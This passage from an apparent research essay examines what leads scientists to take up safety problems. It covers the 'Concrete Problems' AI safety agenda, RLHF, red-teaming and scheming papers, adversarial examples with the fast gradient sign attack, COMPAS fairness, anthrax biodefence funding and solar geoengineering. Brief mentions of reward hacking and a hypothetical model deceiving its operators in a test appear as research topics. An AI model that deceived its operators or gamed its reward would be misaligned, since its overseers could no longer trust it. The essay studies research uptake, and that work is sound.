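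A student could build a small simulated world with a vase in it, measure how often the robot broke the vase and try to reduce the number. The student didn't need a view on whether AI might end civilisation. The paper therefore made it easier to start, and it let people who disagreed about the long-term risk work on the same experiment.

Other researchers adopted this way of dividing up the subject. *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) describes a workshop meant to bring together people working on near-term and long-term safety. Its topics included side effects, reward hacking and safe exploration, alongside fairness and verification. But the three main conferences accepted only nine safety papers that year. An agenda and a workshop were evidently not enough to make the subject common in the main proceedings, although the count excludes workshop papers, where most early work may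 have appeared.

*A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces the field's directions through 323 dated events, links "Concrete Problems" to a 2017 paper on training AI systems from human preferences. That line of work led to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the preferred ones. Preprints on RLHF rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025.

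The agenda doesn't deserve credit for all 1,777. Amodei and Paul Christiano co-wrote both the 2016 and 2017 papers, so in the first step they were following their own plan, not taking up the problem as newcomers. The later growth came after RLHF had helped make chatbots useful and had become standard practice in machine learning. Many of the people writing about it probably wanted a better product and had never read the agenda.

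Cit
ation counts are decent evidence that a research agenda gave people a shared vocabulary, but poor evidence that it changed what they studied. A citation shows that researchers knew of a paper or copied the reference from someone who did. If a robotics group has studied safe exploration since 2012 and begins citing "Concrete Problems" in its introductions in 2017, the agenda gains citations even though the group's research hasn't changed. Conversely, a student might choose a topic because of the agenda and then cite only the technical papers that followed it.

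A more useful comparison would count the newcomers, before and after 2016, to problems the agenda listed and to similar problems it left out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that listed problems went from 20 newcomers a year to 60 and the others from 20 to 45. The difference-in-differences estimate would be 15 extra newcomers a year. As with prizes, the estimate would be too high if the agenda listed problems that were about to attract more researchers anyway.

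### Do visible failures persuade more than arguments?

Many researchers think that people take up a safety problem when they see a real system go wrong, and that arguments about future systems make little difference. Some of Gates's interviewees said they would need to see examples of the problem in current systems to become interested. The complaints about speculation in the reading study also support this view. But these are people's predictions of what would persuade them, which aren't always accurate.

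The conference papers partly fit this view. Far more of them are about red-teaming than about scheming, which researchers had mostly discussed as a future danger. But jailbreaks are also easier to study, and interpretability, the most common subject, didn't grow out of any one dramatic failure.

Seeing AI succeed can also change researchers' minds. ChatGPT was released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the year by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. It had moved by only one year in the previous six. Bengio also says that ChatGPT changed his mind about the risks, and it impressed people mainly by how well it worked. But researchers' stated views on what should be done changed little, with the share who wanted safety prioritised more rising only from 68% to 70% between the two surveys.

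A visible failure may attract researchers more by giving them something to study than by persuading them that the risk is real. A student who reads an argument that a future system might deceive its operators has nothing to measure, but once a model does this in a test, the student can try to reproduce, explain and prevent it. If so, deliberately building small examples of a feared problem could attract researchers about as well as waiting for an accident.

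An experiment could separate these possibilities. A funder could randomly divide willing conference authors into three groups, have a researcher talk through the arguments with the first, show the second a current model misbehaving, and leave the third alone. It would then count the safety papers each group published instead of asking about beliefs. Suppose 5% of the third group publish on safety within three years and either treatment raises this to 8%. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 1,000 people per group, ten times as many as Gates interviewed. If each conversation or demonstration took an hour, the two treatments would take about 2,000 hours in total and would probably cost less than many of the grant programmes whose effects remain unknown.

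## What happened when other safety problems were put to scientists?

Academics took up adversarial examples and algorithmic fairness within a few years, before either had much dedicated funding. Both gave students something they could measure at little expense. Anthrax research multiplied after 2001, when American funding rose sharply, even though new laws made the work slower and more expensive. Solar geoengineering has had a Nobel laureate's support since 2006, but objections to the research itself have stopped its best-known outdoor experiments.

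### Adversarial examples in image recognition

In December 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify an image. A year later, Ian Goodfellow and two co-authors published an attack that needs only one extra calculation per image:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, L the model's error and ε the largest change allowed to any pixel. The gradient shows whether making a pixel brighter or darker would increase the error, and the attack moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases it. These tiny changes add up. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values. If a simple linear classifier gives them weights with an average size of 0.05, moving each value by 0.03 can shift the output by 3,072 × 0.05 × 0.03, or about 4.6, which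 may well be enough to change the answer.

A student could run this attack on public images with an ordinary graphics card. The result also came with a clear score, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Dedicated funding came later, when DARPA, the American military research agency, announced a programme on defences in 2019. By November of that year, a reading list by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2018) already linked to more than 1,000 papers on adversarial examples.

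Carlini's full list had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A group there is continuing the list with a classifier trained on the original entries, and had found 2,806 more papers by 1 September 2026. That is about 240 a month, compared with an average of at most about 180 between late 2019 and September 2025. The subject still seems to be growing, unless the classifier is more inclusive than Carlini was. Hardly any of the early papers appear in the narrow conference count of AI safety research.

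Growth in machine learning as a whole explains some of the increase. NeurIPS accepted 360 papers in 2013 and 1,428 in 2019, so almost any question about neural networks would have attracted more people. Security researchers had also spent years studying how to get past spam filters and malware detectors, and could apply the same skills to images.

In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) classified papers cited by 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. Both kinds were rare until about 2015, and attack papers outnumbered defence papers from 2016. CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, had 4.6 attack papers for every defence paper, but NeurIPS and ICML had slightly more defence papers than attack papers. Some of the reviews cover a single type of attack, so the ratios depend partly on which reviews Zhang chose.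 Zhang associates the rapid growth after 2016 with benchmarks, workshops and standard assumptions about attackers, but these could equally be a result of more people working on the subject.

According to Zhang, the imbalance exists because an attack needs to work only once, while reviewers expect a defence to withstand every attack they can think of. Many defences failed, and in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* Carlini (2020) describes how he and three colleagues spent two months breaking thirteen more. Justin Gilmer and colleagues had objected in 2018 that real attackers rarely need to keep their changes invisible. Somebody trying to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, rotate it or draw on it. So the clear score led researchers to write thousands of papers on a version of the problem that was easy to measure but only loosely resembled the danger.

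### Algorithmic fairness after COMPAS

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Its reporters had obtained scores and later criminal records for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, the program had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high score meant much the same for both groups, because similar shares of Black and white defendants with high scores went on to reoffend.

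ProPublica released its data, so anyone could check both claims. They turned out to be compatible. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed that the error rates of any such program must satisfy

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

where p is the share of a group that reoffends, and PPV is the share of people labelled high-risk who do so. FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program wrongly labels high-risk, and FNR is the share of reoffenders whom it misses. Suppose that PPV is 60% and FNR is 35% in both groups, but half of one group reoffends and 40% of the other. The program then wrongly labels 43% of the first group's non-reoffenders and 29% of the second's. Making those two figures equal would require PPV or FNR to differ instead.

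A public argument had become a mathematical problem with a surprising answer. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan released a related proof in September 2016, only four months after the investigation, and discussed COMPAS in it. Because the proof addresses the dispute directly, it is better evidence of influence than a rising number of papers would be.

But research on algorithmic fairness had started earlier. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published a mathematical definition of fairness in 2012, and a workshop series on fairness in machine learning began in 2014. The European Union adopted its data protection regulation a month before ProPublica's article, and a bestselling book about harmful algorithms came out a few months after it. The article may have sped up the growth of a field that would have grown anyway.

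A new conference on fairness, accountability and transparency (now called FAccT) first met in February 2018, with fewer than 20 papers in its proceedings, and accepted about 40 the next year. Lawyers and social scientists could publish there alongside computer scientists, and all of them could add papers to their CVs that the main machine learning conferences might not have accepted. People had to be working on fairness already to fill the conference, so it can't have started the growth, but it probably helped them stay in the field. Dedicated money again arrived late, when the National Science Foundation and Amazon announced a joint $20 million programme in 2019.

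In *It's COMPASlicated*, Michelle Bao and colleagues (2021) criticised researchers for using the free COMPAS dataset as a general test of fairness methods, with little attention to how courts and police produce the data. For instance, the records show who was arrested again, not who committed another crime. If police arrest one group more readily, a method can score well on the data and still be unfair.

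### Dangerous pathogens after the anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, infecting 22 people and killing five. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH, soon had far more to spend on defence against biological weapons. The figures in the table come from NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005). The last row is spending on research project grants divided by their number.

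| Biodefence at NIAID | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $42 million | $187 million | $1,162 million | $1,600 million |
| Research project grants | 95 | 190 | 491 | 741 |
| Average per grant | $0.28 million | $0.24 million | $0.42 million | $0.64 million |

Restrictions tightened at the same time. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, traces them to 1995, when a man with ties to a white supremacist group used a forged letterhead to open an account with a laboratory supplier and ordered plague bacteria. From 1997, laboratories had to register before sending or receiving listed pathogens. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 extended registration to everyone who possessed these pathogens, barred certain people from handling them and required background checks.

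Kostoff, Morse and Oncu (2008), in *Structure of the Anthrax Research Literature*, found that scientists were publishing about ten times as many anthrax papers a year as in the early 1990s. Most of the leading institutions increased their output only after the 2001 anthrax letter attacks. The United States went from publishing about 2.5 times as many papers as the next country to more than 12 times as many. Scientists everywhere had heard about the attacks, but most of the new funding was American, so the difference suggests that money mattered. But American scientists also had more reason to fear another attack, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

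In 2010, Dias and colleagues examined the effect of the laws by comparing research on anthrax and Ebola with research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the laws didn't cover. New authors entered the restricted fields after 2002, even after allowing for funding, and no such influx occurred for *Klebsiella*. Many of the newcomers soon left. Morse suggests that some were graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees. Scientists who won targeted NIH grants also moved away from the topic after a few years.

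The money bought far fewer papers than before.

| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (unrestricted) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Dividing by the fall for *Klebsiella* leaves an additional fall of about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. The laws may have caused part of this additional fall. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that scientists complained to Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, about paperwork and about spending research money on guards and cameras. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an army laboratory, waited about a month for access to the most secure rooms in 1998. By 2010, new staff needed six to nine months to get into even the next level down, which could take up more than a third of a two-year postdoc.

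Morse points out that the study by Dias and colleagues ignored what kind of research the money paid for. Work with infected animals in secure laboratories is expensive whatever the law requires. Morse co-chaired the government committee that designed the original rules and so has some stake in the matter, but NIAID's figures support the point. The average biodefence grant more than doubled between 2001 and 2004, and NIAID was directing researchers towards drugs and vaccines, which take longer to yield results than basic biology. A budget that grows 38-fold in three years will probably also fund less productive projects.

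In 2005 more than 750 microbiologists signed an open letter saying that biodefence money was drawing people away from other subjects. They counted a 41% fall in grants for research on common model bacteria. NIAID replied that they had looked at only four of as many as 30 review panels that handled such grants, and that the number of grants it made outside biodefence had risen from 3,242 in 2001 to 3,376 in 2004. NIAID was defending its own budget, and a stable total doesn't rule out a decline in one branch of microbiology. NIAID didn't deny that scientists were moving, and described this as normal for a new field.

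NIAID's success rates suggest that many researchers applied for biodefence grants. In 2004 it funded 25.9% of biodefence applications and 23.5% of others. Dividing the number of awards by these rates gives about 1,200 biodefence applications and 3,600 others. In Kitcher's lottery model, researchers keep moving to the better-funded problem until an application for either problem is worth about the same. The similar success rates fit this fairly well, although biodefence grants were larger.

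Some of the growth was only existing work under a new label. NIAID acknowledged that general microbiology funds had paid for much of the work on anthrax and plague before biodefence money did. The biodefence list covered more than 50 organisms, including tuberculosis, influenza and *Salmonella*, so many scientists could get the new money without changing what they studied.

Researchers' interest in bioterrorism faded before the funding did. Mulakoli (2026), in *Global trends in bioterrorism and biosecurity research publications (1997–2025)*, found 1,222 papers, with a peak of 112 in 2004. NIAID's biodefence budget was still above $1.6 billion in 2005. This literature is separate from laboratory work on pathogens and much smaller, but its early peak shows how quickly researchers can lose interest after a frightening event.

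### Solar geoengineering after Crutzen's essay

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting more sunlight, for example by releasing sulphur particles high in the atmosphere. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 showed that this can work when it lowered the average global temperature by about half a degree Celsius. Few climate scientists wanted to discuss doing it deliberately until August 2006, when Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, published an essay calling for research. Even then, some prominent scientists argued that publishing the essay was irresponsible.

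Papers became much more common soon afterwards. In *A bibliometric analysis of climate engineering research*, Belter and Seidel (2013) found that more than half of the articles from 1988 to 2011 had appeared since 2008. That count includes articles on removing carbon dioxide from the air. About 30% of the publications were commentaries and other non-research items, compared with 8–15% in related sciences, so a large part of the early growth was people arguing about the idea.

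Crutzen's standing probably made the subject more respectable, but other events could also explain the timing. Emissions kept rising, the Royal Society published a major report on geoengineering in 2009, and the Copenhagen climate summit ended that year without a binding agreement. Simulations were also easy to run for groups that already had a climate model. From 2011, a shared project gave them standard scenarios to simulate, such as dimming the sun just enough to offset a quadrupling of carbon dioxide.

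Two planned outdoor experiments met opposition and never took place. A British team planned to pump water up a one-kilometre hose held up by a balloon, to test equipment that might later carry particles. It postponed the test in 2011 after protests and cancelled it in 2012, amid concerns about a patent application and the lack of rules for such research. A Harvard team planned to test a balloon platform over Sweden in 2021 without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected along with environmental groups, and the flight didn't go ahead. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

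Critics worry that research will weaken governments' determination to cut emissions, and that a technology is hard to stop once scientists have developed it. They also doubt that the world could ever agree on how much to cool the planet. Few claim that the particles would fail to cool it. In 2022 a group of academics called for an international agreement under which governments would neither fund the technology's development nor allow outdoor experiments. Supporters of research reply that a desperate government might use the technology anyway, and that it would be better to know the side effects beforehand. The dispute depends largely on whether research makes use more likely, and there is little evidence either way.

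Objections to geoengineering appear to have affected what kind of research scientists do more than whether they do any. Modelling continued while field tests stopped. Opposition might not be the only reason, since field tests cost more and need more people. Anthrax researchers could continue by complying with legal restrictions, whereas geoengineering teams had no agreed procedure that would have satisfied their critics. Governments may now be more willing to fund this research. Britain's ARIA committed about £57 million in 2025 to a programme that includes small outdoor experiments.

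### Ten technology fields

Snodin and Kinniment studied ten technology fields, which allows a broader comparison, although most of these fields aim to build something useful rather than prevent harm. They judged that eight had become self-sustaining and no longer depended on a few backers. The two exceptions were atomically precise manufacturing, which aims to build objects by positioning individual atoms or molecules, and Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, a programme to repair the damage that ageing does to the body.

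Two of the 29 factors were present in all eight successful fields when they became self-sustaining and missing from both unsuccessful fields in 2020. One was an early prototype, a device that does at least part of what the finished technology should do. The other was that mainstream scientists did not oppose the field. Snodin thinks it unlikely that both unsuccessful fields lacked the same two factors by chance.

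Chance is a little more plausible than that suggests, because there were so many factors to compare. Suppose each of the 29 factors was missing from exactly two of the ten fields, picked at random. Ten fields form 45 possible pairs, so there would be about a 14% chance that at least two factors were missing from exactly the two unsuccessful fields. In fact, fewer than 29 factors are missing from exactly two fields, which lowers the figure, but factors also tend to occur together, which raises it.

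Opposition from established scientists could plausibly hold a field back. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued publicly that the molecular assemblers proposed for atomically precise manufacturing could not work. Twenty-eight researchers on ageing signed a 2005 article dismissing the programme for repairing ageing. People like these review grant applications and papers, so a junior scientist who joins a field they oppose can expect less funding and less credit. But the critics may have been right that the goals were too far off. In that case, the fields stayed small because they made little progress, which would also explain the lack of prototypes and the opposition.

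How fields are coded for opposition is also debatable. Snodin describes a period in the 1990s when scientists saw RNA vaccines as a dead end and not worth funding, because the treatment had deadly side effects in animals. Two researchers spent about a decade solving the problem. The field is coded as having no opposition when it became self-sustaining, so either opposition can fade once results improve, or it is hard to distinguish from ordinary doubt.

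A prestigious advocate wasn't necessary, since most of the eight fields became self-sustaining without one. DNA nanotechnology depended for about 20 years on Ned Seeman, who kept producing results until there were enough good projects for other groups to join. An advocate may still help, and Snodin thinks Richard Feynman's interest probably helped quantum computing. All eight fields had funding beforehand that allowed for failure, but the two unsuccessful fields had also had it for at least a decade, so such funding isn't enough.

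The eight successful fields took a median of 18 years to go from the first deliberate work on a technology to a self-sustaining field (5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years). That median is too low because it leaves out the two unsuccessful fields, which had already been going for 31 and 40 years. Including them puts the median between 19 and 26 years. The dates are also uncertain. For example, the 63 years for cultured meat count from the 1950s, when one enthusiast began working on it.

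These findings rest on limited data. Snodin and Kinniment chose fields they knew or could easily read about, and had trouble finding ones that had failed. They usually spent 10 to 20 hours on each field, relying heavily on Wikipedia and web searches, and often recorded a factor as absent if they found no evidence of it. The same person decided when a field became self-sustaining and which factors were present, and may have favored years when several factors appeared at once. They did not test cause and effect.

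### Which factors recur?

| Case | Easy first experiment | Dedicated money early | Eminent advocate | Opposition or restrictions | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Yes, with a clear score | Little | Not needed | Little | Over 1,000 papers within six years |
| Algorithmic fairness | Yes, with public data | Little | Not needed | Some from industry | Its own conference within two years of COMPAS |
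| Dangerous pathogens | No | Yes, a great deal | Not needed | Strict laws | More papers, but fewer per dollar |
| Solar geoengineering | Only in simulations | Little | Yes | Strong objections to the research itself | More modelling, few field tests |
| Eight established technologies | Prototypes in all | Yes | In a minority | No mainstream scientific opposition | Self-sustaining after 5–63 years |
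| Two other technologies | No prototypes | Yes, for a decade or more | Not decisive | Mainstream scientific opposition | Not self-sustaining after 31 and 40 years |

An easy first experiment seems to make researchers more likely to take up a problem. This is the most believable pattern here, mainly because better evidence from engineered mice and the Kinect sensor supports it. But an easy first experiment doesn't guarantee uptake. Most neglected human genes already had experimental data that researchers could have followed up, and few did.

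The evidence for a pattern in funding is much weaker. It would make sense for dedicated funding to matter more when a laboratory needs guards and infected monkeys than when a student needs only a graphics card. But dangerous pathogens are the only expensive safety problem in the table that received a lot of money, and the table has no similar problem that received none to compare it with.

These cases support no reliable conclusion about eminent advocates. Geoengineering had one and grew, but so did subjects that didn't depend on one, and the study of scientific prizes covers far more cases. The evidence on opposition is only slightly better. It comes from two technologies that also lacked prototypes, and from geoengineering, where critics objected to the consequences of success, not to the science.

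These cases are also weak evidence that dramatic events lead researchers to take up a problem. Anthrax research followed an attack, fairness research a newspaper-style investigation and geoengineering research a famous essay, but people remember those events because the fields grew afterwards. A fair test would take all the dangers that scientists warned about in a given year, including the forgotten ones, and count how many researchers each had attracted ten years later.
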